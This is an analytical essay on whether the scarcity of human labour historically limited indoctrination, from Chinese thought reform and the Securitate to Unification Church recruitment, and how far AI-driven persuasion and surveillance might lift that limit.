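# Did the need for human labour limit indoctrination, and does AI remove that limit?

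## What does it mean to say that labour limited indoctrination?

Indoctrination is a sustained effort to make people hold certain beliefs or values while discouraging them from examining them. Governments, political parties and religious movements have practised it. One of the most thorough attempts was thought reform, the Chinese Communist practice of changing a person's outlook through study, confession, criticism and group pressure, often in confinement. The Party ran a national campaign of thought reform among intellectuals in 1951 and 1952, and used similar methods in prisons, government offices, peasant organisations and "revolutionary colleges".

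Practices like these took a great many people. Cadres (trained and politically trusted officials who carry out a party's work among ordinary people) ran the study groups and pressed for confessions. Secret police forces relied on informants, who usually worked part-time and often without pay. Some targets also had a handler, who was assigned to one or a few targets and persuaded, supervised or directed each individually. Several writers now argue that the need for so many people kept such practices small, and that artificial intelligence removes this limit because it can talk to and watch millions at little cost.

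The people who carried out indoctrination did three kinds of work: persuading, watching and guarding. Persuading means changing minds, for example by leading a discussion, answering objections or befriending a newcomer. Watching means gathering information, which includes both writing reports and reading them. Guarding means confining or punishing people. One cadre in a prison might do all three in an afternoon, but a chatbot that can argue with a prisoner cannot lock the cell, so a machine that can do one kind of work cannot necessarily do the others.

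A single target could take up a great deal of this labour. Katherine Verdery, an American anthropologist doing fieldwork in Communist Romania, caught the attention of the Securitate, the country's secret police, after she rode a motorbike into a military base. The file she later obtained ran to 2,781 pages (Verdery 2019), all of which people had to produce. She was suspected of being a foreign spy, and few Romanians probably had a file like hers.

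### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each target took many hours of work by trained and trusted people.
2. The supply of such people capped the number of targets.
3. AI can do the same work cheaply.
4. So the cap lifts, and the same practices can reach far more people.

Records of staff and hours are evidence for or against the claim that each target took a lot of work. They include how many cadres a study group needed, how long recruiters spent on each newcomer, and how many officers and informants a secret police force had per head of population.

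It is harder to establish that the supply of staff capped the number of targets, because a practice can use a great deal of labour without running short of it. Useful evidence would show what happened when the supply changed. Romania offers a small example. The Securitate set out in 1957 to strengthen its network of informants, and the Wilson Center's *State Violence and Social Control in Communist Romania* puts the network at 12,000 to 13,000 people in early 1958 and at 30,000 by October 1960. A state that could more than double its informants in under three years did not face a fixed supply and had been choosing how many to recruit. Informants are among the easiest workers to recruit, though, and a regime may find it much harder to double its trained cadres.

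Experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders provide evidence about whether AI can do the work of indoctrination, as do the surveillance systems that governments already run. But each kind of work has to be assessed separately, since an AI that persuades well may not be able to guard people.

Replacing the labour that limited indoctrination would expand it only slightly if another shortage set a limit nearly as low. For example, if labour capped the number of targets at 4,000 and another shortage would have capped it at 4,100, free labour would add only 100 targets. Targets' attention may be one such shortage, and field experiments are the best test of it because people in them can ignore the message. The history of prisons and police forces is the place to look for others.

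### Who has made the argument

Each writer listed below argued that people had been the scarce input in one part of indoctrination, but none set out to explain the history of thought reform.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford argued that language models, the AI systems that produce text, could write convincing propaganda in place of human writers (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). They also foresaw chatbots that would work on targets one at a time. Their cases suggest that labour was short. Operators of fake accounts repeated the same wording so often that the repetition gave them away. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, ran a news site staffed partly by invented journalists, and it failed after those journalists began to plagiarise one another. Writers were easy enough to hire,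 but it was harder to find ones the operation could trust. Another Russian operation hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, and some of them looked into the publication and found out.

Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a machine saves money. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *r* the number a person can review in an hour, *p* the share of machine-written posts good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one. Then *n* usable posts cost *nw/h* if people write them. A machine has to produce *n/p* drafts to yield *n* usable ones, and someone has to check each draft, so the cost is (*n/p*)(*c* + *w/r*). Where *c* is negligible, the machine is cheaper whenever

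*r/h* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, using a model saves labour when a person can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. If they can read ten, each usable post takes half as many human hours, which is still far from eliminating the labour. As models improve, the usable share, *p*, approaches 1 and the saving grows. An operator who stops checking the drafts needs no reviewers.

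This calculation, however, is per post, not per mind changed. Goldstein and colleagues listed four things a propagandist needs: a model that someone has built, access to it, a way to distribute what it writes, and an audience whose beliefs change in response. Making text less expensive to write does little to help with distribution or to change the audience's beliefs.

In the same year, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote about how labour limits the watching of people in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, on his site Schneier on Security. He separated surveillance, which records where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, from spying, which records what they say. Phones and credit cards had already made surveillance cheap, but spying still needed someone to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier expected AI to do that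 work. On his account, labour had stopped limiting surveillance years before language models were any good.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has given the argument its widest audience. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in the *Atlantic*, Harari (2018) warned that AI could erode the advantages of democracy and concentrate power in a small elite. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he adds the example of Gheorghe Iosifescu, a Romanian computer scientist who arrived at work one day in 1976 to find an agent of the Securitate, the secret police, sitting at his desk. The agent watched him in silence all day, and kept doing so for thirteen years.

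Harari then estimates how many agents it would have taken to treat everyone this way. Agents have to sleep, so he reckons at least two for each of Romania's twenty million citizens, or forty million in total. The Securitate had about 40,000, he writes, along with 400,000 civilian informers. Recruiting more would not have solved the problem, because a daily report on every citizen would have sent headquarters 7.3 billion reports a year, with nobody to read them. The regime would also have had to watch its own agents.

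Harari's figure for full-time agents looks too high. The Wilson Center's *Inside the Securitate Archives* gives some 14,000, with between 400,000 and 700,000 part-time informers. The lower figure strengthens his case, if anything, because forty million is nearly three thousand times that number and about a thousand times his own. Harari is also more guarded than some accounts of his book suggest. Business Today's *From living rooms to borders* (2024) says the book predicts the annihilation of privacy, but Harari writes that annihilating it "may become possible". His arithmetic covers only surveillance, not how many Romanians a fully staffed Securitate would have turned into believers.

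Later versions of the argument added guarding. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". In a passage that the commentator Mike Magee quotes, Amodei argues that today's autocracies are "limited in how repressive they can be" because they need humans to carry out their orders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay names four technologies that autocracies could turn on their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to a person over years, and strategic advice from AI. Together, these cover persuading, watching and guarding.

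*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the point about guards more fully. A government depends on its police, intelligence services and army, so it cannot antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Automated forces would weaken that check. The idea that rulers need willing helpers is centuries old, and both Étienne de La Boétie and Hannah Arendt wrote about it. It differs from Harari's limit, which is the number of hours agents can work, because it depends on whether people will obey, as when a soldier refuses to fire.

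The word "bottleneck" comes from a team at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write that AI helps to overcome a "historical bottleneck of limited human workers" in spreading disinformation, running coercive personalised campaigns and carrying out scams. They base the phrase on Goldstein's report and measure nothing historical themselves. Their experiments show that AI can replace skilled persuaders in text conversation, and even surpass them.

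In the same paper, Hackenburg and colleagues also write that existing attitudes and scarce attention have historically held back lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either limit. Logins and identity checks can keep a persuasive system from reaching its targets. Outside a paid survey, it is also hard to get a stranger to spend fifteen minutes in a text conversation about policy. The paper therefore suggests two possible limits on persuasion in the past, too few workers and too little attention, and it matters a good deal which took effect first.

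### The bottleneck in numbers

A bottleneck is the scarcest input to a process; adding more of any other input does not raise output. For indoctrination the idea fits into one line:

**people changed = success rate × the smallest of (labour hours ÷ hours per target), (attention available ÷ attention needed per target) and (places of confinement)**

Each of the three terms in brackets is a number of targets. The labour term is how many people the staff have time to watch and persuade. Watching is included because someone has to read the reports on a target before a cadre can use them. The attention term is how many people will listen for long enough. The last term is how many people the organisation can hold, assuming one target per place per year. It applies only to practices that confine people, and not, for example, to a movement that recruits in the street.

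In an invented example, a regime has 1,000 cadres who each work 2,000 hours a year, and each target needs 500 hours of their time. The cadres' two million hours are enough for 4,000 targets, and if one in ten converts, the regime gets 400 conversions a year. If AI then supplies unlimited labour, the next limit is the number of places of confinement, say 6,000, because attention is plentiful when prisoners have little choice about listening. The regime now reaches 6,000 targets and converts 600. Labour was the original limit, and removing it raised conversions by half.

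Most of that gain does not require much AI. Two million hours spread over 6,000 targets is about 333 hours each. A machine that took over a third of the cadres' work would therefore let the regime handle as many targets as one that took over all of it, because the regime would have to build more prisons before it could handle any more.

Small changes in the success rate can matter just as much, as some variations on the same invented case show.

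| Invented case | Targets reached | Success rate | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cadres, 500 hours per target | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| Unlimited AI labour, 6,000 places | 6,000 | 10% | 600 |
| The same, but AI persuades less well than cadres | 6,000 | 6% | 360 |
| The original cadres with a better method | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |
| Unlimited AI labour, no confinement, attention for 50,000 people | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |

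In the third row, the regime has all the labour it could want but converts fewer people than before. The last row is closer to what people usually fear from AI, a system that talks to everyone without locking anyone up. It reaches more than twelve times as many people as the cadres did, and whether the regime gains from this depends on how far the success rate drops when people are free to leave. At a 1% success rate the gain is modest, but at 5% the system would convert 2,500 people, more than six times the original figure.

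The formula simplifies the practices it describes. Its terms affect one another: a target who gets 500 hours of attention is presumably likelier to change than one who gets 50, so cutting the hours may cut the success rate too. Places of confinement need guards, so the third term also depends partly on labour, and a machine that could guard would raise it. The formula also treats the supply of labour as fixed, but the Securitate found more informants once it wanted them. It is still a useful check on any claim that AI removes "the" limit, because anyone who applies it has to ask how much higher the next limit is.

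### Outward compliance and conversion

The formula does not define what counts as a person changed, and the labour needed depends heavily on that definition. Outward compliance is saying and doing what is demanded without believing it. Conversion is a change of belief or values that lasts after the pressure ends. A confession in a cell can reflect either, and the official who hears it often cannot tell which. A regime's own count of the people it has reformed is therefore likely to include many who had only learned what to say. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask again after release, when an honest answer no longer brings punishment.

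Compliance is by far the less labour-intensive of the two, because fear makes people restrain themselves. Harari argues that the Securitate's real power lay in making people think it might be watching, so that they took care over what they said and did. Schneier likewise expects people who know they are under constant watch to conform and censor themselves. Neither effect requires an officer for every citizen. With some 14,000 full-time agents, the Securitate had about one for every 1,400 Romanians.

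The force does not seem to have sought much more than compliance, at least from dissenters. According to the Wilson Center account, after Nicolae Ceaușescu took power in 1965 it turned from executions and deportations towards discrediting critics in public or encouraging them to emigrate. The government had probably given up on changing the minds of the critics it encouraged to leave.

Conversion requires work on each person separately, which accounts for the 500 hours in the invented case. Suppose that keeping someone outwardly obedient takes only five hours of watching a year. The same 1,000 cadres could then cover 400,000 people rather than 4,000. The other terms in the formula also become less restrictive, because a person under surveillance does not have to pay attention to anyone, and a regime that wants obedience needs cells only for the few people it makes an example of. Labour is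 thus more likely to be the bottleneck for compliance than for conversion, and cheap AI labour could greatly extend compliance while doing much less for conversion.

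## How many people did thought reform take?

Thought reform took an enormous number of hours, but officials put in only a small share of them. Prisoners worked to reform other prisoners, and students other students, without pay and often in the hope of an earlier release or a better report.

Much of the detail comes from people who left China in the early 1950s. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton spent seventeen months in Hong Kong talking to them for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed twenty-five Westerners who had gone through thought reform in prison, many of them within days of their release, and fifteen Chinese, most of whom had gone through it at a university or a revolutionary college. He typically spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner. The Chinese had all chosen to leave the mainland, and Lifton counts them as failures of thought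 reform, so they could describe the method well but could not show how often it worked. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker studied the same kind of prison through fifteen interviews, looking for Americans who had either changed their views or held out.

### Three and a half years in a cell

Lifton's fullest example of the prison method is a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent, who had practised in China for twenty years. Five armed men arrested him in Shanghai and took him to a detention house, where his cell already held eight Chinese prisoners. Prison officials had selected them because they were well advanced in their own reform, and each hoped that helping to reform a newcomer would count towards his own release. They sat Vincent on the floor, formed a circle around him and took turns shouting that he was a spy, which they called "struggle".

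Vincent did not face an official until several hours later. A judge, with an interpreter and a secretary, then questioned him for ten hours, until six in the morning. When Vincent kept denying everything, the judge ordered handcuffs, then chains for his ankles, and sent him back to the cell.

Vincent did not sleep for eight days and nights. He spent most of each night with the officials and the day with his cellmates, who were also prisoners. They kept him standing, denounced him, and did what he could not do with his hands behind his back, such as opening his trousers. One wrote down his confession from the night before as he dictated it, and others noted his words and expressions. The cell chief, also a prisoner, reported to the officials every day and returned with instructions. If the three officials each worked eight hours a night and the eight cellmates each worked twelve hours a day,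 the officials put in 192 hours over the eight days and the prisoners put in 768, or four-fifths of the total.

Vincent's first confession, on the second night, described a spy ring he had made up. The judge rejected it because the details did not fit together. Vincent then tried to recall every conversation he had had with friends and associates in twenty years. After three weeks the officials had him report on other people, and he spent two weeks listing everyone he knew in China, with their addresses and activities. The lists gradually turned into denunciations. About two months after his arrest he began learning to describe his past from "the people's standpoint". He had once mentioned to an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, and his confession described this as supplying military intelligence to a spy.

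At that point the officials took off the chains, let him sleep eight hours a night and spoke to him kindly. He spent two or three weeks rewriting the confession in more detail, then joined the study sessions that the cell chief ran for ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist newspaper or pamphlet, and the others gave their opinions and criticised one another's. The criticism soon extended to daily habits, and a man who took up too much room while sleeping was accused of "imperialistic expansion". Even at ten hours a day, three years of study comes to more than 10,000 hours led by a fellow prisoner.

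The judge revised the confession after a year and again in the third year, each time making it shorter and more believable. Vincent finally signed versions in French and Chinese in front of photographers and film cameras. Soon afterwards the judge sentenced him to three years, counted them as already served, and expelled him from the country. The other Westerners in Lifton's study spent between one and five years in prison, and they were also sentenced only shortly before release.

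### Why prisoners made good staff

Using prisoners to reform other prisoners meant that fewer officials were needed, and Schein and colleagues think it also worked better. A newcomer could trust a half-reformed cellmate more than a judge because the cellmate was still a prisoner, but the cellmate sided with the authorities enough to keep up the pressure. He also learned the newcomer's vulnerabilities by living with him. Of the many possible predictors of which Americans changed, the only one that stood out consistently was that they had gone through intense struggle with cellmates more reformed than themselves and had come to identify with one or more of them.

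Using such cellmates still took labour, because somebody had to reform them first and the prison had to place them with the right newcomers. A group of prisoners could also turn against its captors. Some European prisoners in Lifton's study pronounced the word "people" in two ways, one for its ordinary meaning and one for the Party's, which excluded them.

In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, Hinkle and Wolff (1956) examined released prisoners and drew on experts they could not name. They traced the interrogation methods to ordinary police practice, much of it older than the Russian Revolution, rather than to a secret science of the mind. Soviet interrogators mainly worked to get a signed confession. The intensive indoctrination of political prisoners was largely a Chinese practice, and it took far more labour, most of which came from the prisoners' cellmates.

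Romania went furthest in using prisoners. At Pitești prison between 1949 and 1951, inmates led by Eugen Țurcanu tortured other inmates, most of them students, until they confessed, betrayed their friends and renounced their religion and families. Victims then had to torture others to prove that they had changed. The administration needed few extra staff because the victims became the workforce. Estimates of the number of victims range from under 1,000 to about 5,000. Their statements under torture are poor evidence of what they believed. In 1954 the regime itself tried Țurcanu and other inmates and executed most of them.

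### Colleges and workplaces

The revolutionary colleges applied the same method to people who were nominally free. One of Lifton's Chinese interviewees, Hu Wei-han, had worked with the Communist underground as a student and entered North China University, outside Peking, hoping for a place in the new regime. The college divided the roughly 3,000 students in his section into classes of a hundred, each with a class head and three cadres, and divided each class into groups of ten led by a student. The course on the history of society opened with a lecture to a thousand students that lasted more than five hours. The groups then discussed it nearly all day, every day, until the next course began. Most students stayed for six months.

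With four officials for a hundred students, each official had twenty-five students. If each official worked sixty hours a week for twenty-six weeks, that came to about sixty hours of official time per student, compared with perhaps 1,800 hours of discussion with other students. At that rate, the 1,000 cadres in the earlier invented example could handle about 33,000 people a year rather than 4,000.

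For the first two weeks the cadres mostly left the students alone to get to know one another, and Hu's group talked freely about their families, frustrations and beliefs. What they said later became material for criticism. At the end of each course, every student wrote a "thought summary" and read it to the group, which then attacked its failings. Some quiet members turned out to belong to the Party or its Youth Corps. The college moved these activists between groups so that Hu's always had one or two to apply pressure. It also held meetings of 3,000 students at which one person either confessed lurid misdeeds and thanked the government or was publicly denounced.

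Hu's own conduct shows a weakness in this kind of labour. As group leader he had to report to a cadre at least once a day on each member's attitude, and the college relied on these reports for information. He disliked informing, so he used the correct language and said as little as he could. He had also secretly turned against the Party, and had nightmares in which he feared he was talking in his sleep.

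Outside the colleges, the groups took up less of the day but reached many more people. Whyte's *Small Groups and Political Rituals in China* (1974, reissued 2022) describes groups of eight to fifteen people in factories, schools, communes, offices, labour camps and military units. They met for study, criticism and self-criticism, and relied on peer pressure. Schein and colleagues put the time at one to four hours a day, Sundays included. One factory they describe held half an hour of criticism at four o'clock, a group newspaper reading at six and ninety minutes of political study at seven. During national campaigns, members had to memorise the slogans and compose their own.

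About one person in ten in an average production unit was a propagandist, a term that included group leaders and organisers. If one leader attended every session of a group of ten, that leader spent between 37 and 146 hours a year per member. The system would have needed some 63 million leaders to cover all of China's 630 million people. The Party could consider using so many only because it drew them from the workplaces and used them part-time.

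### Milieu control

All these reports and discussions contributed to what Lifton calls milieu control, control over everything a person sees, hears, reads, writes and says to others. It also extends to private thoughts, because someone without outside information has little to test them against. In George Orwell's *1984*, this control is exercised through a machine, the two-way telescreen. Lifton writes that the Chinese used a "human recording and transmitting apparatus" instead, and that it achieved greater psychological depth.

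Vincent's cell suggests why. The cellmates who watched him also persuaded him, and each task helped with the other. A telescreen could have recorded his silences, but his cellmates treated silence as a fault. They told him he must have a problem, made him state it, and argued until he said he was convinced. If he went a week without producing any "wrong thoughts", they accused him of resisting his re-education.

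The control was never complete. Hu escaped his group by spending as much time as possible in the college library, which held only Communist literature. He had preferred to believe that the college was misapplying Communist principles, but reading Lenin there convinced him that it was following them, and he came to doubt the whole system.

### How many stayed converted

Lifton visited many of his Western subjects again three or four years after their release. He judged that only one of the twenty-five, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was a truly successful convert. He knew of one or possibly two more among the scores of other former prisoners he had heard about. The twenty-five had each been imprisoned for one to five years, so it took between 25 and 125 years of imprisonment in total to produce one such convert.

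Most of the others had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest, though many still struggled with guilt and fear from the experience. Some also felt it had made them stronger or more sensitive to other people. Vincent had begun to change back within days. One evening in Hong Kong he told a Chinese merchant that he felt guilty of his crimes, and the next morning he wrote to his wife denying them. By his last interviews he was calling his captors cruel.

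Schein and colleagues found no American who had switched his basic loyalty to the Communists. Some praised their captors in stock phrases on release, then took between a few weeks and a year to drop their new views. A very small number kept some of the new attitudes, such as guilt about their own privileges and a stronger concern for the poor. They concluded that the Chinese had very few successes with American civilians despite putting vast effort into the programme.

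One in twenty-five probably understates what the method could do to people who stayed in China. Most of the Westerners arrived opposed to Communism and went home to families and colleagues who shared their old beliefs. Schein and colleagues argue that a new belief needs support from other people to last. They cite an informal survey of converts from the evangelist Billy Graham's New York crusade, in which only those who joined local churches kept their faith. A Chinese student who went from a revolutionary college to a government office would have had such support every day.

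It is much harder to establish how many Chinese people really changed. Lifton describes a shifting mixture of enthusiasm, compliance, withdrawal and resentment, sometimes all in one person. In 1957, during the Hundred Flowers campaign, the Party invited intellectuals to criticise it, and Lifton thinks the response surprised the Communists as much as anyone. If so, officials still could not tell outward compliance from conversion after years of confessions and daily reports.

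### The prison camps of the Korean War

The Chinese used a less intensive version of thought reform on captured soldiers in Korea. According to Hinkle and Wolff, the Chinese adapted the mass indoctrination of prisoners of war that the NKVD, the Soviet security police, had developed after taking custody of German captives in 1943.

Lectures took the least labour of any part of thought reform. An instructor and an interpreter could address a whole audience in an afternoon, although the prisoners did not have to say anything. Schein and colleagues reprint a British chaplain's account of a lecture in January 1952, when an instructor spoke through an interpreter for several hours to prisoners squatting on a freezing floor. He told them that they were dupes of Wall Street, that the Chinese could justly have killed them as war criminals, and that they should study in return for this leniency.

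The captors got prisoners to take part in small steps. According to the blog Global Dashboard, they would have a man admit that America had faults, then write out and sign a list of them, then share it in a discussion session or a radio broadcast. The blog quotes Schein as saying that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, and that most collaborated in ways that seemed trivial to them. The captors used harsher treatment to obtain false confessions. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, Biderman (1957) sorts the methods that the Chinese used on captured American airmen into eight types, all of which served to produce compliance. He found that about half of the 235 Air Force men who came home had some direct experience of attempts to obtain false confessions.

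As an army psychologist, Schein had interviewed prisoners returning from Korea before he studied the civilians. He concluded that the indoctrination itself had changed few minds. The Chinese had been much more successful at breaking up the prisoners' own groups, which left men with nobody to back them if they refused. The prisons in China needed a strong group in the cell to press the newcomer, while the camps in Korea only had to stop groups from forming. Good figures for the number of instructors per prisoner are lacking, but the camps seem to have used far less labour per man than the Chinese prisons did, and they mostly got compliance.

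After the armistice, about 4,400 American prisoners returned home and twenty-one, roughly one in 200, refused to. Even those twenty-one were not necessarily converts, since a man who had informed on his fellow prisoners had reason to fear a court martial at home. Many Americans took the refusals as proof that brainwashing worked, or that their soldiers had become weak. Biderman disputed such interpretations in a later book, *March to Calumny* (1963), and argued that American prisoners in Korea had behaved no worse than those in earlier wars.

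### Officials in Uyghur homes

The Chinese government has sent officials to do much of the work in person in Xinjiang, a region of western China with 11 million Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch's *China: Visiting Officials Occupy Homes in Muslim Region* (2018) describes how the effort grew. Starting in 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 cadres from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch people. In October 2016 they started a second campaign, "Becoming Family", in which about 110,000 officials visited households in southern Xinjiang every two months. In December 2017 more than a million cadres spent a week living in people's homes, mainly in the countryside.

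That was about one official for every eleven Muslims in the region, whereas the Securitate had one full-time officer for every 1,400 Romanians. The comparison overstates the difference in labour, because the visitors in Xinjiang had other jobs. Some went to a villager's house after a day at the office, bringing their own bedding. Even so, a million people for one week equals about 20,000 people working full-time for a year.

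The stays became routine in early 2018, at a minimum of five days every two months, or thirty days a year. Some places demanded more. Wensu County required each cadre to spend at least eight days a month in villagers' homes, and in Bayin'gholin prefecture every family had to receive cadres for up to fourteen days a month. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse.

The visitors recorded each family's household registration, political views and religion. They also reported "problems", from a dirty house or heavy drinking to strong religious belief, and submitted photographs. They taught Mandarin and "Xi Jinping Thought", led the national anthem, took families to the weekly flag-raising and warned against pan-Islamic ideas. They were supposed to do this through heart-to-heart talks, and to help with sweeping, planting and applications for benefits whether or not the family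 wanted help. Amnesty International's *In-person surveillance by local government officials* notes that the programme calls these cadres "relatives".

Qelbinur Sidik, an ethnic Uzbek woman from Xinjiang, told ABC 17 News that her assigned official visited once every three months at first, but was staying for a week each month by the end of the year. She said that he pressed her to drink with him and, when drunk, wanted her to sleep with him. Uyghurs abroad said that during such visits their relatives were under threat of being sent to an internment camp. An Associated Press report in Dawn cites estimates that the camps held as many as one million Muslims. There are no reliable totals for the guards and teachers who ran them.

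When the government sent these officials, it was already collecting DNA and voice samples, inspecting smartphones and running checkpoints, so digital surveillance had not removed its need for people. An official who stayed overnight with a family could see whether they prayed and lecture them about it. It is unknown whether the lectures changed anyone's beliefs. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch expected the policy to deepen resentment.

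### Labour and results compared

In the table, "est." marks a figure calculated from assumed working hours or from an official minimum.

| Case | Who did the work | Staff or hours per target | Duration | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westerners in Chinese prisons | Judge, interpreter, secretary and eight cellmates, in Vincent's case | First eight days: 192 official hours and 768 prisoner hours (est.); total unknown | One to five years | One clear convert among Lifton's 25 |
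| Revolutionary college | Class head, three cadres and fellow students | One official per 25 students; about 60 official hours each (est.) | Usually six months | Unknown; Lifton's interviewees had all left China |
| Workplace study groups | Colleagues, about one in ten of them propagandists | 37 to 146 hours of a leader's time a year (est.) | One to four hours a day, with no fixed end | Unknown |
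| Korean War camps | Instructors, interpreters and discussion groups | Unknown | Until release, for most by 1953 | Much collaboration, little conversion; 21 Americans stayed |
| Pitești prison | Inmates, with the administration's backing | Unknown | 1949 to 1951 | Unknown |
| Xinjiang home stays | More than a million officials at the peak | At least 30 days per household a year (est.) | Routine from early 2018 | Unknown |
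| Xinjiang camps | Guards and teachers, number unknown | Unknown | Indefinite detention | Unknown |

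## How much work did it take to recruit one member of a religious movement?

For a religious movement that recruited in the street, winning one lasting member usually took hundreds of hours of other members' time, and sometimes thousands, nearly all of it unpaid. Such a movement has to find people willing to listen, and they can go home whenever they like, whereas Chinese prison officials could keep a man in a room with his persuaders for years.

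### Friendship before belief

The best-known account of how this worked is *Becoming a World-Saver*, by the American sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), which describes a small group on the West Coast that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. They changed the names to protect its members, but it was the first American branch of the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in Seoul in 1954. They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but never joined.

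A missionary they call Miss Lee arrived in a university town in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. The group then moved to a large city, where it gained fifteen more by mid-1963. Lofland and Stark concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

1. The person had felt acute strain for a long time, for example over a failed career or an unhappy marriage.
2. They tended to see their problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones.
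3. They had come to think of themselves as a religious seeker.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of a course.
5. They formed a bond with at least one member, or already had one.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or none that held them back.
7. They spent time with committed members every day.

Recruiters could not create the first four conditions, so they had to look for people who already met them. The first six were enough to produce what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professed the belief but did nothing for the movement. Only the seventh turned verbal converts into total converts, who gave the movement their time and money.

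Converts formed bonds with people in the movement before they accepted its beliefs. Miss Lee recalled that when she first grew attached to the Korean founder and his followers, she "could not agree with the message intellectually". One of her own converts, a graduate student, still had doubts weeks after he had turned his life over to her. Lofland and Stark write that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

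Existing friendships saved Miss Lee a good deal of work. She met a housewife called Bertha, who joined, as did Bertha's friends and neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice. Alice's husband Merwin joined next, and then Elmer, who worked with Merwin at a plywood plant. Of these first five converts, only Bertha joined without already knowing a convert.

All five professed the belief many months before they acted on it. They began to act on it when Miss Lee moved into Alice and Merwin's house, a few dozen yards from the other two women. In the city, members gave top priority to getting newcomers into their communal houses. They took eleven months to persuade one German woman to leave her private apartment, but within two months of moving in she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication. Outside ties could still defeat this effort. A newly married student left the group for his wife even though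 he still thought its message was probably true.

If Miss Lee worked 2,000 hours a year, her first five converts took about 800 hours each. The next fifteen probably took more work each. If the first five each spent twenty hours a week recruiting for the next two and a half years, and Miss Lee kept up her own pace, they spent 18,000 hours in total, or 1,200 per convert, not counting any help from newer members.

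Each convert became a recruiter, so the movement gained labour as it grew. By the end of 1964 it had more than 150 adherents, seven times as many as eighteen months earlier. But the British sociologist Eileen Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, puts its Western membership at perhaps a couple of hundred by the end of the decade. The two counts may define membership differently, but having many more recruiters had not produced a matching number of lasting members. If labour had been the only limit, the movement should have kept growing at close to its earlier pace.

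The seven conditions rest on fifteen converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information, a small base for a general theory. According to Breschel, Lofland later maintained that he had not meant the model for wider use. Snow and Phillips (1980) tested it on a Buddhist movement in America in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, and Greil and Rudy compared case studies of several groups in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*. The bond with members and the intensive contact had the most support, and these conditions also take the most labour.

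### The weekend workshop

By the 1970s the church had a more organised method, and Lofland revised his account to match, a change the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls dramatic. His 1978 version has five phases: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. A member struck up a conversation with a stranger in a public place and invited them to dinner and a lecture. If that went well, members invited the guest to a weekend in the country, where they filled every hour and there were no outsiders. They showered the guest with affection, then drew the guest step by step into full-time work. Lofland also criticised his first model for treating converts as too passive.

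Members practised showing affection. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit called Chris learning "love-bombing", which combined flattery, a constant smile and a gaze aimed two inches behind the other person's eyes. At Camp K in California, where Barker did some of her research, staff asked guests to describe their dreams before breakfast each day and told them what the dreams meant.

The best figures on how well the workshops worked come from Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). ("Moonie" was the popular name for a member, and members now find it derogatory.) Barker's later account of the research, *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), explains that she spent about two years negotiating access and insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more,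 and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers lists questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 workshop participants and 1,621 workshop applicants.

Barker then tracked more than 1,000 people who signed up for the church's live-in workshops in and around London during 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of the book in the *Spectator*, reports that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

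The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests through similar workshops in the United States at around the same time. About seven in ten left after the first weekend, and nine joined. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers, though with so few guests the true joining rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. Both studies began with people who had already agreed to spend a weekend at a workshop, so the rate among everyone members stopped in the street must have been far lower, though nobody seems to have measured it.

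Sexton notes that guests were never left alone. If one member accompanied each guest for sixteen hours a day over two days, each guest took 32 hours of members' time. With one guest in ten joining and one in twenty-five still a member two years later, that comes to 320 hours for each person who joined and 800 for each who stayed. These estimates leave out the street work, the work of lecturers and cooks, and the longer workshops that followed.

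Much of this labour only replaced people who had left. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unificationists, many indignant listeners complained to the station because they saw members on every busy shopping street. She explained that hundreds might well have joined, but high turnover kept the total small. She doubts that membership across the West ever exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s.

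### Friends and strangers

In 1980, Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge compared recruiting strangers with recruiting members' friends and relatives, using records from a mission of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) in Washington state. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one contact in a thousand led to a conversion. When they first met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, one in two did.

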